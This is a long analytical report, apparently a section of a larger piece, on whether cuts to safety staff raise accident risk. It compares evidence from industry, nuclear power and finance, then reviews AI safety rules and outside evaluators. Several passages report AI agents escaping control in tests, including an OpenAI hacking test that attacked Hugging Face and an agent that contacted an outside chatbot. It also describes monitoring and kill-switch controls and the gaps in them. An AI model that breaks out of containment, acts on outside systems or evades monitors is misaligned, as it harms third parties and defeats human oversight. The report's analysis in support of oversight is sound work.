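The order of events at OpenAI cannot show whether reorganising its safety staff contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Even a complete inquiry into one company could not establish that losing safety staff generally makes accidents more likely, because that requires comparing many organisations. The closest statistical studies compare companies by their finances or owners and do not count safety staff.

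### Why inquiries cannot settle the question

Inquiries follow accidents, so they rarely examine organisations that cut staff and had no accident. The table describes two invented industries, each with 1,000 chemical plants.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that cut safety staff | 800 | 400 |
| Accidents at those plants | 16 (2%) | 16 (4%) |
| Plants that kept their safety staff | 200 | 600 |
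| Accidents at those plants | 4 (2%) | 4 (0.7%) |

In each industry, inquiries into 20 accidents would find earlier staff cuts in 16 of them. Yet the cuts made no difference in industry A, while in industry B a plant that cut staff was six times as likely to have an accident. Telling the two industries apart requires also counting staff cuts at plants that had no accidents. The Baker panel's review of BP's other refineries was a small step towards that comparison.

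Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators who know which part failed can trace the records back to every related cut and warning. The 1998 warning about the RAF's low staffing looks prophetic because a Nimrod caught fire eight years later. Other organisations probably have similar warnings in their files that nobody has reread because no accident followed.

Inquiries are much better at showing how a missing person could have mattered than at measuring how much a typical staffing cut raises the risk. The missing second operator at Texas City, for example, is good evidence that staffing can contribute to an accident.

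### What a fair comparison would need

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes the ideal experiment for testing whether a shortage of money makes workplaces more dangerous. A researcher would take two identical firms, give one of them extra money at random, and compare their injury rates. The equivalent for safety staff would be to remove engineers from randomly chosen plants, which no responsible regulator would allow.

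Researchers therefore have to look for departures unrelated to danger. A relocation like that of Boeing's debris analysts is a reasonable case to study, because people can refuse to move for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. People may resign in protest because they expect an accident, so those resignations are poor evidence.

The researchers would also need staff numbers from before any accident, and accident rates per flight or per hour worked, so that a company does not look dangerous just because it is busier. Someone other than the safety staff should do the counting, because a depleted team may miss faults that a full one would find. A plant with 100 faults whose depleted team finds 30 per cent of them reports 30, and looks safer than a plant with 50 faults whose team finds 90 per cent and reports 45.

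Serious accidents are also too rare to study with a small sample. If cutting staff doubled a plant's yearly chance of an accident from 1 to 2 per cent, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 plants that cut staff and 2,300 that did not for a year to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Most researchers instead count injuries or minor faults, which are common enough to analyse but, as BP discovered, may not rise and fall with the risk of an explosion.

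### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She asked whether an airline had more accidents after a less profitable year. Her model was

expected accidents = D × exp(b × m + other factors)

where D is the number of departures in thousands and m is the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. She estimated b at −0.969, which means that an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher would have about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

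The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.537 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 per cent fewer accidents to very slightly more. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. This makes it less likely that the result arose because some airlines had good managers who were better at both profits and safety.

The link between profit margins and accidents was clearest among small airlines, and there was no clear link among large ones. Rose also analysed incidents, meaning hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents, but among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more. She warned that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, which makes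 incident counts harder to interpret than accident counts.

She lists experienced staff and intensive training among the things airlines can spend money on to improve safety. But she lacked adequate data on this spending, so she could not determine whether struggling airlines had fewer staff working to prevent accidents, older aircraft or less maintenance.

BYU's summary of Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, however, reports that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal. This suggests that accidents are most likely when an airline is close to its profit target and could reach it with small savings.

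### Debt, earnings targets and injuries

Two studies of American workplaces looked at injuries, which gave them far more events to count. Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of 2,251 firms. Some workplaces appeared in the records more than once, so the researchers could compare the same workplace in years when its parent company had more debt and years when it had less.

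A one-standard-deviation rise in debt, equal to about 22 per cent of a firm's assets, was associated with 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year. The average workplace in the sample had about 4.1 injuries per 100 employees, so this is roughly one extra injury a year for every 430 employees. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 per cent. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which is some evidence against injuries causing the debt.

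The researchers then looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unconnected with safety:

- a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits that firms brought back to the United States
- the 2007–08 credit crisis, which hurt firms whose loans happened to fall due
- swings in the oil price, which changed the cash available to other businesses owned by oil producers

In all three tests, more cash was associated with fewer injuries. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent of the average rate. Two of the tests are weaker than the third, because the oil test covered the workplaces of only 19 producers, and in the credit crisis test the firms with loans falling due already differed from the others. But a single flaw is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in three unrelated events, so the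 evidence that more cash reduces injuries is fairly strong.

The effect could still come from cuts to many kinds of spending. Companies might spend less on training and supervision, or keep a worn steel cable in use for another year. Safety practitioners told the researchers that budgets were an important obstacle to their work, but companies do not generally track what they spend on safety.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied pressure from the stock market using data on 868 firms from 2002 to 2011. They compared firms that met analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by up to two cents a share, and so may have pushed hard to get there, with firms that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher in the first group, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing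 to Quarterly Earnings*. In that group 1 worker in 24 was injured, compared with 1 in 27 at the other firms.

Injuries at the pressured firms rose with output per employee and with cuts to discretionary spending, which covers safety and much else. Overwork is therefore a serious alternative explanation to the loss of safety staff, because speeding up the line can injure more people even when the safety department is fully staffed.

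The evidence on financial pressure is mixed. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which workplaces became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought their parent companies and took them off the stock market. Such buyouts usually add debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw's results would lead us to expect more injuries as a result. The new owners may have wanted a good safety record before reselling the companies.

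### Nuclear plants that changed owners

Around 2000, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Critics expected the new owners to compromise safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer shutdowns.

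Hausman found that safety had not declined and may have improved. Her summary for a London School of Economics blog (Hausman, 2014) reports fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers, though the estimates are noisy. The reactors were also producing more electricity. Her explanation is that a running reactor earned its new owner a great deal of money, so a safety problem that shut it down was very expensive. This incentive depends on a regulator with the power to shut a plant down. She also warned that the result might not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has less reason to pay for repairs.

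The evidence that safety did not get worse is stronger than the evidence that it improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, which was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side could measure the chance of a meltdown, and Hausman had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of smaller events she counted.

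The main implication of the nuclear result for staffing is that profit-seeking owners do not always let safety decline. They can have a financial reason to keep good staff when an accident or forced shutdown would cost them more than prevention.

### How close these studies come to staffing

All of these researchers measured financial pressure or ownership, and none counted safety staff. A 10 per cent rise in injuries under financial pressure is therefore not an estimate of how much injuries rise when a safety team shrinks. Linking the two would require evidence that the pressured firms lost safety staff and that this loss caused the extra injuries.

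Less evidence comes from measuring staff directly, and it concerns outcomes other than accidents. The study of 94 US agencies linked turnover to disrupted IT projects, and the research on ambulance companies linked it to lost skill. At X, responses to users' reports slowed after the company cut its safety engineers, but the company also changed many other things at the time. These results support the claim that losing people makes an organisation worse at its work. The further claim that this decline leads to more serious accidents rests largely on inquiries.

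### Incidents at four AI companies

Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, lost control of models during tests. All three disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside organisations' systems. If losing safety staff were the main cause of these incidents, the companies that lost the most should have had the most trouble.

| Company | Known changes in safety staffing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 14 of some 30 AGI safety staff had left by August 2024; three teams closed since that May; safety merged into research in July 2026 |
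| Anthropic | Leader of a safeguards team resigned in February 2026; earlier hired Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI |
| Google | Two AGI safety researchers left Google DeepMind in August and September 2026 |
| Meta | Broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most members to generative AI |

OpenAI's known losses of safety staff are much larger than Anthropic's or Google's. The break-up of Meta's team probably had little to do with how the company contains AI agents. It is also not known how much authority each company's safety staff had, or how many of them worked on the tests that went wrong.

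Since all four companies had an incident, the table cannot show that staff losses made one more likely. Anthropic's case suggests that a company can have such an incident without first losing safety staff on OpenAI's scale, so the departures alone may not explain what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's incident might still have been smaller or shorter with more people watching.

Even a perfect match between staff losses and incidents would have been weak evidence. If two of four companies had lost staff and exactly those two had incidents, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 6.

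Counting incidents does not help much either. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI is hard to interpret without the number of test runs, since 80 in ten million would be a lower rate than 20 in one million. A fair comparison between companies would also need a shared definition of lost control and some measure of how many incidents each company misses. A company with better monitoring, or a greater willingness to publish, could easily report the most incidents.

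AI companies run so many tests that they could do a nearly ideal experiment internally. A company could randomly pick half of its test plans for a safety specialist to review, then use the same automatic monitor to count how often agents break out in each half. The trial would measure only the value of reviewing plans, but it would avoid nearly all the problems of comparing companies.

### Do people who leave make outside checks stronger?

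Safety researchers who leave a company for an evaluator such as METR may improve safety at other companies, so comparing companies can exaggerate the harm done by departures. In a hypothetical example, three companies each have ten incidents a year. Five safety researchers then leave the first company to join an evaluator. Incidents at the first company rise to 14, while the evaluator's work cuts incidents at the other two to eight each, so the total stays at 30. Comparing the first company with its rivals would show a gap of six incidents, although the departures added only four there.

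Indirect evidence supports the value of outside scrutiny. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more financial analysts, and the link was stronger where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers also talked about safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. However, analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies, and they study profits rather than hazards.

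Outside evaluators also depend on the company for access, and the investigators at OpenAI arrived too late to stop the test. Evaluators can probably replace some of the knowledge a company loses, but they can stop work only if a contract or law gives them that authority.

### Would a larger team have changed anything?

Safety staff prevent an accident only if they find the hazard and somebody acts on their warning. Suppose a team of ten finds 80 per cent of serious hazards and a team of five finds 50 per cent. If managers act on nine warnings in ten, the larger team stops 72 per cent of the hazards and the smaller one 45 per cent. If managers act on one in ten, the figures are 8 and 5 per cent. Halving the team therefore does a lot of harm where managers act on most warnings, but very little where they ignore most of them, because even the full team left 92 per cent of serious hazards in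 place.

The objection is therefore right about companies whose managers do not listen to safety staff. Engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching Challenger but were overruled, and a larger group of engineers might have been overruled too. A study that averages such companies with ones whose managers do listen could find only a small effect of staffing.

Caskey and Ozel's results give some reason to think that workplaces are safer when someone has the authority to constrain the employer. Among firms under pressure to meet forecasts, injury rates were more than 6 per cent lower at workplaces with a large union presence, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Unions can hold an employer to agreed rules on workload and safety, although unionised workplaces may differ in other ways. Hausman's explanation of the nuclear results gives a similar role to the regulator's power to close a reactor.

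A lack of authority does not seem to explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June. Lost knowledge is a more plausible explanation than a shortage of staff, because someone with more experience of the agents might have judged the warning differently. However, there is no evidence that such a person had left.

### Could the pace of work cause both?

Rushing at a company may cause both staff departures and accidents. The best evidence that pace alone affects safety comes from American metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices, which a single mine can hardly influence. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, even though the mines were earning more. Higher prices meant that the output lost to each hour of safety work was worth more. Changes that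 gave mines more cash without making extra output more valuable reduced injuries.

A similar rush in AI could create a misleading link between departures and incidents. The table shows 100 invented teams, half of them racing towards a launch. Racing teams have a 30 per cent chance of an incident and the others 10 per cent, whether or not anybody leaves.

| | Teams that lost staff | Teams that kept staff |
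|---|---|---|
| Racing | 12 incidents in 40 teams (30%) | 3 incidents in 10 teams (30%) |
| Not racing | 1 incident in 10 teams (10%) | 4 incidents in 40 teams (10%) |
| All teams | 13 incidents in 50 teams (26%) | 7 incidents in 50 teams (14%) |

Teams that lost staff had almost twice as many incidents, but only because most of them were racing. Cohn and Wardlaw raise a similar possibility for factories. Fast growth can use up cash, and it can also cause accidents by bringing in inexperienced workers and overloading the rest, so factories short of cash may have more accidents even if the shortage doesn't cause them.

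This is the most serious objection in the case of AI, because several of the people who left gave the speed of development as their reason. An incident can also cause departures, when managers reorganise after it or staff resign over it, so departures around the time of an incident may not have caused it.

But a rushed pace could also cause accidents by driving out experienced people who would have recognised a warning. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing teams that work at the same pace but differ in whether they have lost experienced people. They would find no difference in accidents in the invented table, but they might in a real company. If they did, slowing down would prevent some accidents directly and others by giving experienced people a reason to stay.

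## Which rules and checks keep staff and knowledge in place?

Nuclear regulators have set rules on staffing changes without statistical proof that staff losses cause accidents. A company that wants to cut or move safety staff at a British nuclear site must first justify the change, much as it would justify a change to the reactor. Most of the newer rules for AI companies call for them to publish their plans for managing danger but let them decide how many safety staff to have.

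### Treating a staff cut as a change to the plant

Licence Condition 36, the last of the 36 standard conditions in British nuclear site licences, requires the company to keep enough money and people to run the site safely. The company must also grade each proposed change to its structure or staffing by how much it could affect safety, and write down why the change is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can ask to see this justification and can order the company to halt a reorganisation. The company then needs the ONR's consent to restart it.

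A company can't tell whether a staff cut matters unless it knows how many people it needs. The ONR therefore expects each site to keep a staffing baseline, a documented statement of the posts and skills it needs to run safely.

Suppose a control room has one post that somebody must fill day and night. A week has 168 hours, and an operator works 35 of them, so the post needs 4.8 people, or five in practice. If one of the five leaves, the other four cover 140 hours, and the post is empty for 28 hours a week unless they work overtime.

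Operators also take holidays, fall ill and attend training. If these take up a share a of their working time, the number of people needed for p posts is

N = 168p ÷ (35 × (1 − a))

If *a* is 20 per cent, one post needs six people and four posts need 24. A manager who plans for five people per post leaves no time for training, and will probably find training the easiest thing to cancel.

Overtime can hide a shortage of staff. Two people each working 84 hours a week can fill a post that should have six. Operators at Texas City were working those hours, in 12-hour shifts every day, and a chart of each shift would have shown every post filled. A baseline should therefore record hours worked as well as posts filled, and how many people have shown that they can do each critical task. On Boeing's door team, one person out of 24 had shown that they could remove a door plug.

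Britain's nuclear regulator introduced the condition after seeing the damage reorganisation could do. A 1998 safety audit of the Dounreay site in Scotland found that organisational changes and heavy reliance on contractors had weakened the operator's management and technical staff. The condition has two weaknesses. The company grades its own proposals, so the regulator may not look closely at a serious cut that the company calls minor. Staff can also be lost through a series of resignations, which involves no proposal. The company must still keep enough people, but someone has to compare the remaining staff with the baseline to notice a shortfall.

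American nuclear rules set a minimum crew for each shift. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed operator must be at the controls. If a company breaks these rules, the NRC can fine it or shut down its reactor.

An inspector can easily check that a plant has its minimum crew, but this check reveals little about what the crew can do. Sleeping operators still count towards the minimum, and in March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC later restricted working hours, and its general limit of 72 hours in any seven days would have ruled out the schedule at Texas City. The minimum crew rule also covers only licensed operators,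 so a company can cut its engineers or trainers without breaking it.

Since 2017, California has required oil refineries to carry out an assessment before they reduce staffing or change the length of shifts for more than 90 days. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for this kind of rule after the Texas City explosion. The state's workplace safety regulator enforces it. As in Britain, the company does the assessment itself, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the company does it.

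### Independent authority and personal liability

A fully staffed safety team can still be overruled every time if it depends on the managers it checks. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's shuttle safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for money. Investigators of the accident told NASA to give authority over technical requirements to people with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA responded with a system called technical authority, in which engineering, safety and medical officials funded from outside the programme must approve any departure from the requirements in their field. They can take disputes with a programme manager up a separate reporting chain, as far as the head of the agency.

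NASA tested this arrangement in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, who had resigned from the shuttle programme ten years earlier, both recommended against launching Discovery because foam might still break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, arguing that the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal.

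Discovery's safe return does not show who was right, because even a fairly dangerous launch usually succeeds. But the person accountable for the decision heard the objection before the launch and on the record, whereas safety staff had played no part in the decision to launch Challenger. Under technical authority, O'Connor could have his objection heard but could not veto the launch, and NASA enforces this arrangement itself.

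British banking regulators rely more on personal liability. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager personally, but they must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's chief information officer under this regime.

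The regime does not specify how many risk staff a bank must employ. It does protect a little knowledge by requiring the bank to take reasonable steps to give each new senior manager the information needed to do the job, including what the previous manager knows. This covers only senior managers, and only what somebody can pass on in a file or a few meetings.

The regime's record on protecting people who raise concerns is mixed. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job, so staff at other banks could have concluded either that the regime protects whistleblowers or that it doesn't. Liability may also encourage managers to collect signatures, as Knight Capital's chief executive did before he signed his mistaken certificate. When regulators assess whether a manager took reasonable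 steps, they have to ask what the manager checked. Otherwise the regime will mainly produce more written assurances like the letter from TSB's supplier.

### What the AI laws cover

Among new AI rules, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a rule on staffing. The EU published it in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. They also promise to give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power.

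This would have given a regulator a reason to ask what had happened to the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. But the Code sets no minimum, and a company does not have to justify a cut before making it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

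California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they make sure staff follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about these risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. By comparison, the maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

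A company could close its safety team and still comply with SB 53. If its published framework mentioned the team, the company would have to publish the revised framework within 30 days and explain the change. This requirement would at least have given the public an official reason for some of OpenAI's reorganisations.

The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company could therefore have several reasons not to report an attack by agents in a hacking test.

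New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. According to Lawfare, both laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a small company with a dangerous model and two safety engineers could be exempt. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists both laws, along with Illinois' SB 315, as transparency bills that Anthropic backed.

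Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in that essay that transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for four kinds of danger, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. His example is the aviation regulator, the FAA. The FAA had this power over the 737 MAX but was short of experienced specialists when it approved the aircraft. An AI agency would need its own staffing baseline, and would hire from the same small group of people as the companies it regulates.

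SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate, and the company may not use a contract to stop them. An engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

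Journalists and outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of people to whom staff can make protected reports. A safety researcher who tells an evaluator that the company's monitors do not work may have no protection under the law, even if the evaluator is there to examine those monitors. This gap matters more since OpenAI's dismissals in October, which followed a dispute over contact with outside researchers. Even protected employees may lose their jobs first and then have to prove in court that their report was the reason.

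### A board committee and two kinds of promise

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became independent, chaired by Zico Kolter. It reviews safety decisions and can delay a model's release. When OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company under a non-profit foundation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved this power, so a later board cannot abolish the power without answering to them.

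The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so the power to hold back a release would not have prevented it. Committee members also know mainly what staff tell them. The warnings before the attack did not reach even the leaders who restarted the tests, and part-time directors were less well placed to hear of them.

A company can weaken a rule it wrote itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

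A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others go on, the least careful may take the lead, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. But safety staff at Anthropic could previously cite a written promise when they asked for a pause, and now they first have to show that the company is far enough ahead. They will rarely be able to show this in a close race, when people are most likely to cut corners.

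On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. An auditor could compare a company's safety staff with a baseline, if the company has one, but the accord does not require companies to have one and no court can enforce it.

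| Rule | Who can enforce it | What it requires for safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK Licence Condition 36 | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Enough people, and a justification before any cut |
| US nuclear operator rule | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A minimum number of licensed operators on each shift |
| California refinery rule | State workplace safety regulator | An assessment before a lasting cut |
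| NASA technical authority | NASA itself | Separate funding and a separate chain of command, but no minimum number |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Two financial regulators | A named manager for each area and a proper handover |
| EU Code of Practice | European Commission, through the AI Act | Appropriate staff and other resources, but no minimum number |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials | No staffing level; the company describes how it manages risk |
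| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's board and two attorneys general | No staffing level; the committee can hold back a release |
| White House accord | Nobody | No staffing level; internal controls and an outside auditor |

Only the nuclear and refinery rules deal with staff numbers directly. Under the other rules, an AI company could halve its safety team without anyone's permission, though in Europe it might have to explain afterwards why the remaining staff were enough.

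### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outsider working beside a company's staff may notice things that no published framework mentions, such as a monitor that only one engineer can repair. On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company to report incidents and follow its safety practices. Altman soon posted that OpenAI would do the same and promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

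Within days, people were arguing over what those words meant. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such evaluators. OpenAI published its own list of principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives a company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible if the finding would help an attacker, but it can also let a company announce the repair before anyone hears about the fault.

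In October, the evaluator METR proposed a stricter standard under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. METR also wanted private interviews with staff, quick publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

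Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

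Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access for now. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this puts their independence in doubt.

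OpenAI's terms followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, who may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
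| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | One training run; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

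This is less access than an employee has. OpenAI partly conceded the point in a footnote, which said that METR's task was narrower than the one METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

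Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further and argued that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of its scope. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Korbak is in a dispute with his former employer, but the main factual claims from both match the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

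ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see material including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. They can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

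The terms protect unwelcome findings to some extent. Under Apollo's conditions, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out in advance what the group expects to publish. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices and the work worth doing, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

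He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is the largest gap for staffing. An assessor could find that a monitor misses a certain kind of deception without learning that the engineer who designed it left in August. Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that nobody on her team understood the monitor any more, Apollo would find that hard to prove from documents and would need OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, which would be useful, but readers would learn nothing about the monitor from it.

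### Tests an outsider can apply

A regulator, auditor or large customer with enough access can test four abilities that a company needs in an emergency, without having to decide whether its safety culture is good. The first is the ability to find its own incidents.

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In September, according to OpenAI, its own monitor caught an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot during training. The monitor is another AI model that watches the model in training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If OpenAI's account is right, the September case is an improvement. But a list of incidents that the company found first leaves out any that nobody has found.

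Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method would work here. The company and an outside team search the same records separately. If the company finds A incidents, the outsiders find B, and C of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = A × B ÷ C

Suppose the company finds 40 incidents and the outsiders find 20, including 10 that the company also found. The company caught half of the outsiders' incidents, so it probably catches about half of all incidents, and the total is about 80. If both teams tend to miss the same subtle incidents, the true total is higher. The method also requires outsiders to search the records freely, which is one practical reason for METR to want the access an employee has.

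To stop an incident, somebody has to detect it, decide to act, and carry out the stop. OpenAI has done most to speed up the last step. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off any research job's access to AI models. Raj (2026) describes how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job receives an identity number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. The model stops producing output for a job at most 35 seconds after a stop order. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

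CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds are counted from when the order to stop arrives. In July about eight days passed between the start of the attack and the alert that led OpenAI's staff to it, so even with Control Room the attack would have run for about eight days. Cutting off the model may also leave the job's other software running, such as a program that an agent has already started on another company's server.

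Deciding to stop a process can also take longer than stopping it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before the company halts the process. At the rate they communicated in July, the agents would exchange nearly 300 messages and files in 30 minutes. OpenAI has not published an independent test of Control Room or a count of how often it has stopped a job.

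An outside examiner should therefore time the whole sequence in an unannounced drill. The examiner plants a harmless imitation of an escaping agent, starts the clock at once, and stops it when the agent can no longer act. If staff know the date, they will be watching, and the drill will measure only the last two steps. The examiner should repeat the drill at night and after any reorganisation. The examiner should also check that monitoring still has the extra computing power it needs, because a manager with a late project might be tempted to reclaim it. OpenAI puts this extra computing power at roughly 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored.

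Testing whether the company could recover without its usual experts is harder. The exercise in which a newcomer tests a departing expert's documents can also be done with a second team, as long as the people who normally run the system stay silent throughout. Google has run disaster exercises for years, including some in which staff at its Californian headquarters are treated as unreachable.

At an AI company, the second team should also have to decide what is safe to restart. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. This required people who understood every one of those jobs. A fault in Control Room is another case to practise, because it would stop research across the company, and engineers under pressure might look for a way to bypass the system.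 OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside Control Room. An examiner could test this by starting one and measuring how long it goes unnoticed.

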